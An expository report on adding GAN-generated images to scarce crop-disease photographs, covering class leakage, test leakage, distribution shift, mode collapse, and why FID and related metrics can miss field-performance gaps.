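# Mixing GAN images with real field photographs: class leakage, distribution shift and how field tests reveal them

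## GANs, crop disease photographs and why they are mixed

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of neural networks that train against each other. The generator makes images, and the discriminator tries to tell them from real ones. Agricultural researchers use GANs to make up for a shortage of photographs. Software that recognises a leaf disease from a phone picture needs many labelled examples of that disease, and a research group may have only a few dozen. The group trains a GAN on them and uses it to produce several hundred more. It then trains a classifier, the network that takes an image and returns a class such as "healthy" or "black rot", on the real and generated images together. The classifier's accuracy on a farm depends a good deal on what the generated images contain.

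### Why photographs of disease are scarce

Diseased leaves are harder to photograph than healthy ones because they require an outbreak and someone who can identify the disease. According to *LeafGAN* (Cap, Uga and colleagues, 2020), a reliable collection requires growers to raise the plants in strict isolation to avoid contamination, and people who know plant biology to label the images. Even then, which diseases develop depends on the weather, the temperature and disease-carrying insects, so some classes have many images and others have almost none. *From laboratory to field*, a study of learning from few examples, reports that collecting images in open fields adds the cost of sending experts out in different weather, and that rare diseases are especially hard to collect there.

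Very large collections are uneven too. *Robust Plant Disease Diagnosis with Few Target-Domain Samples* (Nogami, Kagiwada and Iyatomi, 2025) uses 223,073 leaf photographs from 23 fields. The training set has 26,861 photographs of mosaic disease on cucumber and 643 of grey mould.

Having many photographs does not guarantee accuracy either. The same training set holds 4,362 photographs of bacterial spot on cucumber, yet the basic classifier scored an F1 of only 1.7% for that disease on photographs from fields or seasons outside the training set. (F1 combines the share of real cases that a classifier finds with the share of its positive answers that are right; 100% is perfect.) Photographs from one field tend to share a plant variety, a background and a camera, so thousands of them may amount to rather few different pictures. A GAN can produce many more images with little effort, but the classifier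 may need more varied ones.

The older way to get more training images is to rotate, crop or brighten existing photographs. Olaniyi, Chen and colleagues (2022) reviewed 59 articles in *Generative Adversarial Networks for Image Augmentation in Agriculture* and argue that such copies add little information because they stay highly correlated with their originals. They consider GANs more promising because a GAN learns from the whole set of photographs and can combine features from different photographs.

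### How a GAN trains

The generator, G, turns a list of random numbers, z, into an image, G(z). Before training, that image is noise. The discriminator, D, takes any image and estimates the probability, from 0 to 1, that it is a real photograph.

Training alternates between the two. In one step G stays fixed: D receives a batch of photographs and a batch of generated images, and the training program adjusts D so that its output rises on the photographs and falls on the generated images. In the next step D stays fixed, and the program adjusts G so that D's output on the generated images rises. The steps repeat many thousands of times. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues, who introduced GANs in 2014, put both into one minimax objective:

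$$\min_G \max_D V(D,G)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)]+\mathbb{E}_{z\sim p_z}[\log(1-D(G(z)))]$$

The first term is an average over real photographs x, and the second is an average over random inputs z. D raises V by giving high values to photographs and low values to generated images. G affects only the second term, which it lowers by making D(G(z)) large. In theory, the game ends when D can no longer tell the two kinds of image apart and returns 0.5 for every image. V is then log 0.5 + log 0.5, or about −1.39. In practice, training a standard GAN is notoriously unstable, as Olaniyi and colleagues point out.

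The objective rewards only resemblance to the training photographs. It penalizes the generator for a convincing leaf with the wrong lesion only if the discriminator, D, detects the difference, and D has no information about farms absent from the training photographs.

### Two designs for crops

A conditional GAN can generate images of a chosen disease, which a plain GAN cannot. Its generator takes noise and a class label and returns an image of that class. Its discriminator also receives the label and judges whether the image is a real photograph of that class. Keeping the label at "early blight" while changing the noise produces a new image of an early-blight leaf each time. Abbas and colleagues used this design for tomato leaves. Their classifier reached 99.51% accuracy with five classes and 97.11% with ten, according to the literature review *Plant Disease Detection and Classification*.

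The other common design starts from a photograph. Image-to-image translation turns one image into another, here a healthy leaf into a diseased one. The obvious way to teach this would be with pairs, the same leaf in the same pose before and after infection, and hardly anyone has such pairs. CycleGAN, which Jun-Yan Zhu and colleagues introduced in 2017, needs only a pile of healthy photographs and a separate pile of diseased ones. It has two generators, G from healthy to diseased and F from diseased to healthy, each with its own discriminator. To the two adversarial objectives it adds a cycle-consistency loss:

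$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cyc}}=\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\lVert F(G(x))-x\rVert_1\big]+\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[\lVert G(F(y))-y\rVert_1\big]$$

Here x is a healthy photograph, y is a diseased one, and the double bars denote the sum of the absolute differences between pixels. A photograph converted from healthy to diseased and back should match the original. Without this term, G could turn every healthy leaf into the same convincing diseased leaf, and its discriminator could still classify the result as real. The term pushes G to keep enough of the original (the outline, the veins, the background) for F to undo the change.

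Cap and colleagues explain the appeal for crops. Diseased plants grown in isolation appear against few backgrounds, whereas healthy photographs come with many, so translation could lend the diseased classes a variety they lack. (LeafGAN, their own CycleGAN variant, steers the change to the leaf and leaves the background alone.)

### The mixing pipeline

In *VitiForge*, for example, Leite, Fontoura and colleagues (2025) began with 950 photographs of grape leaves: 800 healthy and 50 each with black rot, esca and leaf blight. They chose this imbalance to imitate a typical collection. They set aside two test sets: 3,689 photographs of leaves on plain backgrounds and 555 photographs from vineyards. Then they trained three CycleGANs, one per disease, ran photographs of healthy leaves through them, and added the resulting images to the training set until each disease had as many images as the healthy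 class. Finally, they trained standard classifiers on the mixture. They repeated the process with smaller subsets of the photographs; at 10%, each CycleGAN was trained on about five photographs of diseased leaves.

Bringing a class from 50 images to 800 takes 750 generated ones. Chen, Yan and Zhu (2023), in *A Comprehensive Survey for Generative Data Augmentation*, write the result of any such mixing as a weighted average of two distributions. For black rot in the grape study it comes to

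$$P_{\text{mix}}=\tfrac{50}{800}\,P_{\text{real}}+\tfrac{750}{800}\,P_{\text{generated}}$$

So fifteen in every sixteen black-rot images are generated, and the generator learned about black rot only from the same 50 photographs. Of the 3,200 images in the whole training set, 2,250 are generated, and all 2,250 have a disease label.

The same calculation applies whatever kind of model makes the images. Diffusion models, which start from noise and remove it in many small steps, have replaced GANs in most general-purpose image generation, but crop research has moved more slowly. Leite and colleagues cite two studies that apply diffusion models to images of plant disease, by Muhammad and colleagues (2023) and Egusquiza and colleagues (2025), so Nogami and colleagues went too far when they wrote in 2025 that methods based on latent diffusion had yet to reach plant disease diagnosis. Leite and colleagues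 still used CycleGAN as their baseline because it is conventional in the field. The argument for diffusion is that it can add variety, because a model already trained on an enormous general collection can draw on more than the disease photographs at hand.

### Laboratory photographs, field photographs and the fall between them

Much of this research relies on PlantVillage, a dataset that David Hughes and Marcel Salathé released in 2015. Its usual version has 54,306 images of 14 crops and 26 diseases, sorted into 38 classes of crop and condition. The photographers picked each leaf and laid it on a black or grey sheet, according to *A Survey of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. This report calls pictures of a picked leaf on a plain background laboratory photographs, even though some of them were shot in strong sunlight or shade. A field photograph shows the plant where it grows, with other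 leaves, soil, shadows and sometimes part of a hand.

In *Using Deep Learning for Image-Based Plant Disease Detection* (2016), Mohanty, Hughes and Salathé trained classifiers on PlantVillage and reached 99.35% accuracy on held-back photographs from the same dataset. They then collected two small sets of other images, 121 and 119 of them, through Bing Image Search and an online picture library, and checked them by eye. Accuracy fell to 31.40% on one set and 31.69% on the other. This was well above the 2.63% expected from guessing among 38 classes, but too low to be useful to a farmer. Later papers often treat the 31% as a field result; Cap and colleagues, for example, call the images "onsite". The figure actually measures the effect of changing the image source, and with so few images its margin of error is about eight points either way. A 2018 study by Konstantinos Ferentinos is closer to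 a field test. Cap and colleagues report that a classifier in that study, trained only on laboratory photographs, fell from 99.5% accuracy to about 33% on photographs taken under cultivation conditions.

After a decade of better networks, accuracy still falls sharply on photographs that resemble field conditions. Ho-Lam and Nguyen (2026), in *TinyCNN*, trained MobileNetV2, a widely used compact network, on PlantVillage, where it reached 99.77% accuracy. On 252 images from PlantDoc, a collection meant to look more like the field, it reached 28.57%, with a 95% interval from 23.3% to 34.4%. They trained each network only once, but that hardly matters for a drop of 71 points. They attribute part of the drop to the plain backgrounds of PlantVillage. Xiang, Shi and Zhu (2026), in *Quantifying the reliability gap in cross-domain plant disease classification*, made the task easier by keeping only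 the 21 classes that the two datasets share and cropping the 2,081 PlantDoc images to single leaves. Their ResNet-50 classifier still lost 67.7 points and ended at about 32%. Its average confidence was 79.76%, so a user would have had little warning of the errors.

PlantDoc is an imperfect substitute for photographs taken on farms. Its makers gathered the images from the internet, and *A Data-Centric Review of Plant Disease Datasets* (2026) says they include laboratory pictures and watermarked images. Larger or combined models trained on PlantVillage also do better on PlantDoc. *GreenAid*, a paper on a diagnosis system, cites results of 60% and 68%.

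Much of the gap seems to come from training on one kind of picture and testing on another, not just from the difficulty of the images. In *A comprehensive evaluation of lightweight deep learning models for tomato disease classification*, a ResNet-50 trained and tested on PlantDoc's tomato images reached about 80%, though the comparison is loose because that task had only eight classes.

Even a model trained on real field photographs can perform poorly in a new field, because fields differ. Nogami and colleagues cite an earlier analysis by Shibuya and colleagues of more than 220,000 field photographs. When the training and test photographs came from the same field, F1 was between 98.2% and 99.5%. When they came from different fields, it was between 49.6% and 87.6%. These differences between fields are therefore also a problem for a GAN trained on one farm's photographs, however good its images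 are.

### Two kinds of leakage and three failures

"Leakage" has two meanings in this subject. One is class leakage, in which features of one class appear in images generated under another class's label, such as the reddish-brown patches of esca on a leaf labelled black rot. These images teach the classifier to associate features with the wrong class, which tends to make it perform worse.

Test leakage occurs when information from the test photographs reaches the training set and inflates the classifier's score. The simplest case is two pictures of the same leaf, one on each side of the split. Mohanty and colleagues had records of which photographs showed the same leaf for 41,112 of their images, and kept photographs of the same leaf on the same side. Leakage through a GAN is harder to see. If a researcher trains the generator on all the photographs before splitting them, the generated images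 can bring features of the test leaves into the training set, even though the set contains no test photographs. The usual rule, given in Olaniyi and colleagues, is to augment only the training images. This does not prevent leakage by itself, because the generator must also never train on a test photograph. Leite and colleagues took that precaution at every subset size, training each CycleGAN only on the photographs in the subset.

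A mixture of real and generated images can fail in three ways. The first is distribution shift, in which the generated images differ from field photographs. For example, a generator trained on leaves photographed on grey paper reproduces that background. The second is class leakage, in which generated images show signs of the wrong disease. The third is that the classifier may learn generator traces, which are regularities found in generated images but not in photographs, instead of symptoms. This could happen with the grape mixture because all its generated images are labelled diseased and all its healthy images are photographs. An ordinary test can miss all three failures. If the test photographs come from the same laboratory collection as the training set, they have the same plain background, and the few real diseased leaves in the mixture may be enough for the classifier to pass.

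## How generated images drift from the field

Distribution shift, the first of the three failures, matters more as generated images take up more of the training set. Let λ be their share, $p_{\text{real}}$ the distribution of the photographs that the researchers collected, and $p_{\text{gen}}$ the distribution of the generator's images. The weighted average given earlier for black rot then has the general form

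$$p_{\text{mix}}=(1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{real}}+\lambda\,p_{\text{gen}}$$

Take a classifier that has finished training, and write err for its error rate on new images from a given distribution. Its error rate on the mixture is a weighted average of the other two:

$$\text{err}_{\text{mix}}=(1-\lambda)\,\text{err}_{\text{real}}+\lambda\,\text{err}_{\text{gen}}$$

Subtracting the error on real photographs from both sides gives

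$$\text{err}_{\text{mix}}-\text{err}_{\text{real}}=\lambda\,(\text{err}_{\text{gen}}-\text{err}_{\text{real}})$$

For black rot in Leite and colleagues' grape study, λ was 15/16. Suppose, with invented error rates, that a classifier misses 40% of real black-rot leaves and 2% of generated ones. On 800 new images in the same proportions, it misses 20 of the 50 real leaves and 15 of the 750 generated ones, for a total of 35, or 4.4%. The formula gives the same rate, since 15/16 × (2 − 40) is −35.6 points and 40 − 35.6 is 4.4. A researcher who tested only on the mixture would see almost 96% of black-rot images classified correctly, although the classifier misses 40% of the real ones.

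The same weights apply during training. With λ at 15/16, one point of error on generated images counts as much as fifteen points on real ones. A large network can often fit all 800 training images, so it may never have to trade errors on real images for errors on generated ones during training. The imbalance still matters on new leaves, because nearly all the classifier's examples of black rot came from the generator.

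If the two error rates are equal, λ drops out and the mixture gives an accurate score, but the rates can differ widely. Marwood, Baluja and Alon (2023), in *Diversity and Diffusion*, used Stable Diffusion, a model that makes images from text, to produce 1,200 training images for each of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a standard collection of everyday photographs. A classifier trained only on these images (λ = 1) was right on 98.8% of new generated images and 26.3% of real ones. A classifier trained on real photographs scored 80.8% on real images and 72.2% on generated ones. Tests of this kind are called GAN-train and GAN-test. The results suggest that most of the generated images were recognisable but covered only part of what real photographs contain. Stable Diffusion is not a GAN, and a crop mixture keeps some real photographs, so the size of the drop may be different for crops.

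### Two gaps

The photographs that train the generator may also differ from the field. Adding the error rate on field photographs to the equation separates the two differences:

$$\text{err}_{\text{field}}-\text{err}_{\text{mix}}=(\text{err}_{\text{field}}-\text{err}_{\text{real}})+\lambda\,(\text{err}_{\text{real}}-\text{err}_{\text{gen}})$$

If the black-rot classifier missed 60% of cases in a new vineyard, the total gap would be 55.6 points. The difference between the collected photographs and the vineyard would account for 20 points (the collection gap), and the difference between the generated images and the collected photographs would account for the other 35.6 (the generator gap).

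A better generator narrows only the generator gap, which is the difference between generated images and the photographs used to train the generator. It does not narrow the collection gap, which is the difference between those photographs and photographs from the field. Mohanty and colleagues used no generated images, yet their classifier's accuracy fell from 99% on PlantVillage to about 31% on photographs taken under other conditions, so the whole drop came from the collection gap. Even a generator that imitated PlantVillage perfectly would leave that gap as wide as before. Comparing generated images with the generator's training photographs, by eye or with a score, does not measure the collection gap.

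The equation describes a single trained classifier, but the reason for adding generated images is to change the classifier that training produces. Images with new backgrounds could lower the field error itself, depending on what the generator makes. Several things can narrow or distort its output.

### Mode collapse

In GAN training, the discriminator stays fixed while the generator is updated. During that step, the generator does best if it turns every random input z into the one image that the discriminator scores highest, so it gains nothing by producing a second kind of image. Variety returns only when the discriminator learns to reject the overused image, and the generator may then move to another.

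*GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues, 2017) describes mode collapse as a generator putting most of its output into a few small regions. A mode is a cluster of similar images. Each generated image can look convincing even when the set lacks most of the variety in the real data. For a leaf disease, the lost modes might be pinprick lesions, or lesions that have merged along a vein.

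Mode collapse may be harder to notice in a CycleGAN because the model keeps the outline and background of each healthy leaf. A set of 750 translated images can show 750 different leaves even if the lesions follow only one or two patterns.

Some GANs give the discriminator a measure of how much the images in a batch vary, so that it can easily reject a batch of near-duplicates. Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2019), in *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models*, removed this measure from StyleGAN, a widely used GAN. The individual images became more realistic, but the set as a whole became less varied.

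### Too few training images

Rare classes collapse first. Rangwani, Jaswani and colleagues (2022), in *Improving GANs for Long-Tailed Data through Group Spectral Regularization*, trained conditional GANs on deliberately unbalanced collections of small everyday pictures. At the most extreme, the most common class had 5,000 images and the rarest had five. The generators could end up making a single pattern for a rare class, even with two techniques designed for small training sets. Some of the generator's class-specific parameters grew abnormally as their class collapsed, but the discriminator showed none of the usual warning signs.

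Penalizing that growth improved the Fréchet Inception Distance of BigGAN, a large GAN, from 50.8 to 38.4. Lower is better on this score, which is explained below. With 50 images in the rarest class instead of five, the same GAN reached 12.0. The grape study used separate CycleGANs, so the diseases did not compete inside one generator, but at the smallest subset size each generator still had only about five diseased leaves to learn from.

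A small training set can also weaken the discriminator. Brock, Donahue and Simonyan (2018) suggest in *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* that memorization of the training images may explain part of the behaviour they saw in BigGAN's discriminator. A discriminator that has memorized 50 leaf photographs can reject a plausible new leaf image, which pushes the generator towards near-copies of the training images.

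Even a perfect GAN cannot supply symptoms that are missing from its training photographs. If 5% of black-rot cases in the field are at an early stage, the chance that 50 independent photographs of the disease include none of them is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. With five photographs, it is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. Photographs taken in one vineyard on one afternoon are far from independent, so the real chance of missing the early stage is probably higher.

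### Sampling that gives up variety

Generated images can also lose variety after training, when a researcher draws them from the generator. The random input z is normally a list of numbers drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. Brock and colleagues found that BigGAN's images looked better if they redrew every number whose size exceeded a threshold. They called this the truncation trick. At a threshold of 0.5, the spread of each number shrinks to about 28% of its original value, and the images move towards the generator's most typical output.

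Truncation improves individual images but reduces the variety among them. With full truncation, every input yields the same image. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues' fully truncated StyleGAN made realistic faces that covered none of the variation in the real ones. If unusual inputs produce unusual leaves, truncation will remove the faint and atypical lesions first. Picking the best-looking generated images by hand probably has a similar effect.

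Diffusion models have a comparable setting, the guidance scale, which controls how closely an image follows its text prompt. When Marwood and colleagues lowered it from the default of 7.5 to 2.5, the classifier's accuracy on real photographs rose from 26.3% to 43.4%, although its accuracy on generated images fell from 98.8% to 91.0%. At 7.5 the pictures were well lit, saturated and professionally composed, which made them worse training material. At 1.0 they were mostly incoherent, and accuracy on real photographs was much lower.

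Writing a different prompt for every image raised accuracy only a little further, to 45.3%. These images had about 84% of the variety of real ImageNet photographs, on a measure based on how far the images in a class spread around their average. Lack of variety therefore explains only part of the drop from 80.8%.

### Biases copied or strengthened from the training photographs

A GAN reproduces artifacts of data collection along with the subject. The most detailed count of these artifacts comes from a medical study, *The (de)biasing effect of GAN-based augmentation methods on skin lesion images* (Mikołajczyk, Majchrowska and Carrasco Limeros, 2022), which used 37,648 photographs of benign and malignant skin lesions from the ISIC archive. Many contain hairs, rulers or a dark frame left by the instrument. Frames are more common around malignant lesions, so a classifier can use them as a clue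 to the diagnosis.

The photographs were split at random into 30,118 for training and 7,530 for testing. One conditional GAN for both classes and two unconditional GANs, one for each class, were trained on the training photographs. A trained annotator then recorded the artefacts in 6,000 images, half benign and half malignant: 2,000 real, 2,000 from the conditional GAN and 2,000 from the unconditional GANs.

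| Source of 1,000 benign and 1,000 malignant images | Frames: benign | Frames: malignant | Rulers: benign | Rulers: malignant | Short hair: both classes | No artefact: both classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 57 | 251 | 211 | 287 | 96 | 410 |
| Conditional GAN | 84 | 365 | 186 | 110 | 16 | 680 |
| One-class GANs | 78 | 381 | 94 | 41 | 20 | 701 |

The correlation between frames and malignancy was 28.7% in the real photographs, 33.7% in the conditional GAN's images and 36.0% in the one-class GANs' images. The conditional GAN's increase comes mostly from frames becoming more common in both classes, since frames were about 4.4 times as frequent on malignant lesions as on benign ones in the real photographs and 4.3 times as frequent in its images. The appearance of the frames is stronger evidence of amplification, because generated benign lesions had only faint shading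 or frames a few pixels wide, while large round black frames appeared only on malignant ones.

Among rare artefacts, by contrast, short hair nearly vanished, and the GANs never produced dust, paper labels or dates. Mikołajczyk and colleagues conclude that GANs may strengthen strong biases and weaken small ones. But the weak association between rulers and malignancy reversed instead of fading. Rulers were somewhat more common on malignant lesions in the real photographs and more common on benign lesions in both generated sets.

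Generated images had mixed effects on the classifiers. The team added 15,000 generated malignant images to the 4,085 real ones and left the 26,033 benign photographs unchanged. Neither mixture improved F1 on the test photographs, which was 92.0% with real images only, 91.5% with images from the one-class GAN and 89.7% with images from the conditional GAN. The team then pasted five different frames onto the test photographs, one at a time, and counted the diagnoses that changed. On average, a frame changed 129 diagnoses for the classifier trained only on real images, 223 for the conditional mixture and 59 for the one-class mixture.

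The one-class GANs produced images with the strongest link between frames and malignancy, but the classifier trained on their mixture was the least sensitive to frames. This ranking is uncertain because the number of changed diagnoses varied widely from frame to frame. Still, counting artefacts in generated images is not enough to predict how the images will affect a classifier.

In crop photographs, the equivalent of a frame might be a hand. If agronomists tend to hold diseased leaves up to the camera but photograph healthy ones on the plant, a GAN may include fingers in most of its images of diseased leaves. It may also leave out a rare background that would have been useful.

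### When a generator can add variety

A generator's output depends on its random input, its design and the photographs used to train it. The random input contains no information about plants. A GAN trained only on 50 black-rot photographs can therefore blend and rearrange their contents, for example by putting a lesion from one leaf on the outline of another or producing a lesion of intermediate size. This can be useful, since a classifier may learn to rely on the lesion rather than the outline. But a form of the disease that is absent from the 50 photographs will appear only by chance, and the generator cannot distinguish a realistic new form from an unrealistic one.

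New variety has to come from other photographs. With 50 diseased and 800 healthy leaves, a CycleGAN can in principle combine the two sets in 40,000 ways. The diseased class can then use all 800 backgrounds, the benefit Cap and colleagues hoped for, but its lesions still come from 50 photographs. If the healthy and diseased leaves were photographed on the same laboratory bench, translation adds hardly any variety in backgrounds.

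Images from a diffusion model trained on a general collection can lower a classifier's test score because they are more varied than the test photographs. Marwood and colleagues give the example of ImageNet's "whiskey jug" class, which consists of clay jars with distinctive labels. Stable Diffusion is not limited to that kind of jug. The extra variety is useful if the classifier will be used on all sorts of jugs, but it can lower the score on ImageNet's own test photographs. A crop researcher could face the same problem. Generated vineyard scenes might lower accuracy on laboratory photographs while raising it in the vineyard, so a test on laboratory photographs could lead the researcher to discard the better mixture. General collections probably contain many vineyards but few well-labelled photographs of early esca, which would make such a model a better source of backgrounds than of symptoms.

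### What FID measures

The usual score for a generator is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which Heusel and colleagues introduced in 2017. To compute it, a researcher passes the real and the generated images through Inception-v3, a network trained to classify ImageNet photographs, and takes the 2,048 numbers that its second-to-last layer produces for each image. The researcher then finds the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of those numbers for each set. The covariance matrix records how much each number varies and which numbers vary together. With r for real and g for generated,

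$$\text{FID}=\lVert\mu_r-\mu_g\rVert^2+\operatorname{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

Tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If each image had only one number instead of 2,048, the formula would reduce to the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. A lower FID is better, and it is zero only when the means and covariances match.

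They can match when the images do not. Take a single feature, the percentage of the leaf that lesions cover, and 120 images of each kind:

| Leaf area covered by lesions | Real photographs | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (early stage) | 15 | 0 |
| 30% | 0 | 40 |
| 50% | 90 | 60 |
| 90% | 15 | 20 |

Both sets have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 20, so the Fréchet distance between them is zero. Yet the generator has made no images of early-stage leaves, the ones a grower most needs to catch.

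In *Rethinking FID*, Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues (2024) constructed a similar two-dimensional example. They moved four clusters of points steadily apart while holding the overall mean and covariance fixed, and the calculated distance stayed at zero. The formula equals the true Fréchet distance only if both sets are normally distributed, and the team found that Inception features of a large set of real photographs clearly are not.

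Generative precision and recall separate realism from variety. Generative precision is the share of generated images that resemble real ones; generative recall is the share of real images that the generator could plausibly have made. (Recall for a classifier is something else, the share of real cases of a class that it identifies.) To estimate them, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues surround each image with a sphere in feature space that reaches to its third-nearest neighbour in the same set. Let S(R) be the region covered by the spheres around the N real images r, and S(G) the region covered by those around the M generated images g:

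$$\text{precision}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}[g_j\in S(R)]\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[r_i\in S(G)]$$

The symbol **1** equals one when the condition in brackets holds and zero otherwise. In the lesion example, generative precision is 80/120, or 67%, because no real leaf has 30% cover. Generative recall is 105/120, or 87.5%, even though recall for the early-stage leaves alone is zero. The stages need separate scores because an average over a whole class can hide a missing stage.

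Real generators show the same pattern. BigGAN had a good FID for ImageNet's "Lemon" and "Broccoli" classes but very low generative recall. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues explain that images in such classes differ little from one another, so a generator can miss much of the variation and still produce a set close to the real one. The same is probably true of photographs of single leaves on plain paper. In the skin-lesion study, the conditional GAN had the best FID, 7.0, but a generative recall of only 0.44, and its images produced the weaker of the two mixtures.

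Two further problems are especially serious for crops. The first is sample size. Researchers usually compute FID from 50,000 generated images. *MIND* (2026), which proposes a replacement, points out that the covariance matrix lacks full rank when a set has no more images than the 2,048 features, so fifty black-rot photographs are far too few.

The other problem is that early lesions are small. Nishankar, Sanjeewani and Perera (2026), in *M3-Score*, altered tumour regions in brain scans and then healthy regions of equal area. A distance based on Inception features responded only about 1.05 times as strongly to the tumour changes as to the healthy ones, compared with 1.4 to 1.8 times for features from a network trained on radiology images. Inception features may be just as insensitive to early leaf lesions. Specialist features may not always do better, though. Nishankar and colleagues cite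 an earlier comparison by Woodland and colleagues in which ImageNet features agreed with medical experts more closely than features from radiology-trained networks did.

FID also usually misses the collection gap, because the reference set is normally the generator's own training photographs. A GAN trained on laboratory photographs can therefore reach an excellent FID by generating excellent laboratory photographs. Using field photographs as the reference would be more informative, but it requires many of them. *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset* reports that when the reference images are widely dispersed, FID can worsen even as the generated images improve. Field photographs are usually more dispersed than laboratory ones, so FIDs computed against the two are not comparable.

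### What could replace FID

Some proposals still use a single score but calculate it differently. Jayasumana and colleagues use features from CLIP, a network trained on 400 million captioned images, with a distance called maximum mean discrepancy. This distance does not assume a normal distribution and works with smaller samples. They compared a full image generator with a deliberately weakened one. The weakened version had the better (lower) FID, 18.4 against 21.4, but human raters preferred the full version in 92.5% of comparisons. The full version also did better on the new score.

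In *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026) average the Fréchet distance over six feature spaces, after dividing each distance by the one for new real photographs, so that real photographs score 1. Their work also shows that a very low FID now means little. New real ImageNet photographs have an FID of 1.68, and the team trained generators to reach 0.72 by optimizing FID directly. Human raters still preferred real photographs to images from the strongest generator in the study, and the team's best scores on the six-space average were about 1.8.

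To find out what has drifted, Lee and Kim (2026), in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, split the distance into contributions from separate directions in feature space and match those directions to visual concepts. For Stable Diffusion, 24% of the FID came from a single direction that ran from cluttered scenes to simple pictures of one object. The generated images tended towards the simple pictures. If crop generators drift the same way, their images will show fewer of the overlapping leaves and shadows found in the field. A similar analysis with concepts such as background clutter or lesion size would give crop researchers something specific to correct.

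A third line of work develops better measures of variety, because generative recall can rise when variety falls. When a generator drops some kinds of image, its remaining images can lie farther apart, so the spheres around them grow and may take in more real images. In Nishankar and colleagues' brain-scan test, recall rose as they removed modes. The coverage score from *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (2020) avoids this by drawing the spheres around the real images and counting the spheres that contain at least one generated image. In the same test, coverage correctly fell. By this score, one diffusion model's scans covered only 38% of the real distribution, although they were close to real scans in fidelity.

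Coverage can still overstate how well a generator represents the real images. If ten early-stage photographs lie close together, one generated image among them can make all ten count as covered. *CADMA* (2026) pairs each generated image with at most one real image, so only one of the ten would count. Within covered regions, unpaired real images indicate that the generator makes too few images of that kind, and unpaired generated images indicate that it makes too many. In controlled tests with a known answer, *CADMA*'s average error was 0.027, compared with 0.209 for ordinary coverage and 0.035 for a metric from *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (2025). By default, though, *CADMA* sets the size of each sphere by the distance to the seventieth-nearest real image, so a class of 50 photographs is too small for the default setting.

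In *Position*, Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025) tested the measures of realism and variety then available with a series of simple checks, and every measure failed many of them. They also observe that an indirect score is useful only when the quantity of interest is impractical to measure. For a crop classifier, that quantity is accuracy on new field photographs. A few hundred labelled photographs from farms not used in training are enough to estimate it, far fewer than a trustworthy FID requires.

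## Class leakage: generated images that show the wrong disease

The 2018 BigGAN paper uses the term class leakage. Brock and colleagues noticed that in some partly trained models "images from one class contain properties of another". They listed this separately from faults earlier papers had reported, such as mode collapse and images made of texture blobs instead of objects.

Longer training does not always remove class leakage. In *Large Scale Qualitative Evaluation of Generative Image Model Outputs* (2023), an analyst used software to group images from two finished versions of BigGAN by visual similarity. One group contained 100 images that a single version had generated under two different labels, yet they looked virtually identical. Another group, of fairly realistic dishrags, suggested leakage between dishrags and a second class. The other version had not collapsed on the two labels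 in the first group, so the classes themselves were not the whole cause.

Leakage puts the wrong disease in some images of a class, whereas mode collapse makes the images of a class too similar. Researchers call it class confusion when the whole image belongs to another class. Leakage and collapse can happen together, as in the 100 near-identical images with two labels.

Ordinary labelling errors start with a person who files a photograph of esca under black rot, whereas leakage can arise even when every training label is right. A generator also copies labelling errors and multiplies them. If two of 50 black-rot photographs really show esca, a generator that imitates the 50 perfectly will put esca in about 30 of every 750 images it makes. The generated images look the same in both cases, so the way to tell the two problems apart is to check the 50 photographs.

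### Classes share almost all of the generator

Many conditional GANs, BigGAN among them, use the label only to rescale features. At each layer, filters turn the image-in-progress into a set of feature maps, or channels, which might respond to edges, veins or brown patches. The generator standardizes each feature value h and then adjusts it for the class y:

$$h\;\rightarrow\;\gamma_y\,h+\beta_y$$

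Each class has its own γ and β, but all classes share the same filters. A layer with 512 input channels, 512 output channels and 3×3 filters has about 2.36 million shared weights, but only 1,024 numbers that depend on the class. BigGAN shares even more, because it computes those 1,024 numbers from one short list of numbers per class, using a mapping common to all classes.

Sharing filters lets a disease with 50 photographs use leaf outlines, veins and lighting learned from a class with thousands. But the same filters may draw the brown patches of both black rot and esca, and a poorly learned γ can then fail to suppress the wrong patch. This would explain why leakage showed up in partly trained models, since a class's own parameters are trained only on images of that class, while the shared filters are trained on every image.

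### Common classes fill in for rare ones

The generator has few images of a rare class to learn from. CIFAR10-LT, a standard test collection, has 12,406 small pictures in ten classes, from 5,000 airplanes down to 50 trucks. A training batch of 128 pictures contains on average about 52 airplanes and 0.5 trucks, and around 60% of batches contain no trucks.

Rangwani, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *NoisyTwins*, trained several versions of StyleGAN2 on this collection. The basic version, which used image augmentation to expand the training data, collapsed on the rare classes. After they added contrastive conditioning, a loss that rewards similarity between images of the same class and differences between images of different classes, the generator stopped making rare classes and produced common ones under their labels, with cars in place of trucks and airplanes in place of ships.

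| Version of StyleGAN2 | FID | Average FID within each class, using CLIP features | Rare classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| With augmentation | 31.73 | 11.59 | Collapsed |
| With contrastive conditioning | 19.97 | 11.35 | Replaced by common classes |
| With the 2022 penalty on class-specific parameters | 22.10 | 9.94 | Partly confused with other classes |
| With NoisyTwins | 17.74 | 7.24 | Varied and mostly of the right class |

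The overall FID, where lower is better, improved by more than a third even though the generator had stopped generating the rare classes. FID doesn't take labels into account, so a realistic car labelled "truck" still counts as a realistic image. When the distance was calculated separately for each class, it barely improved.

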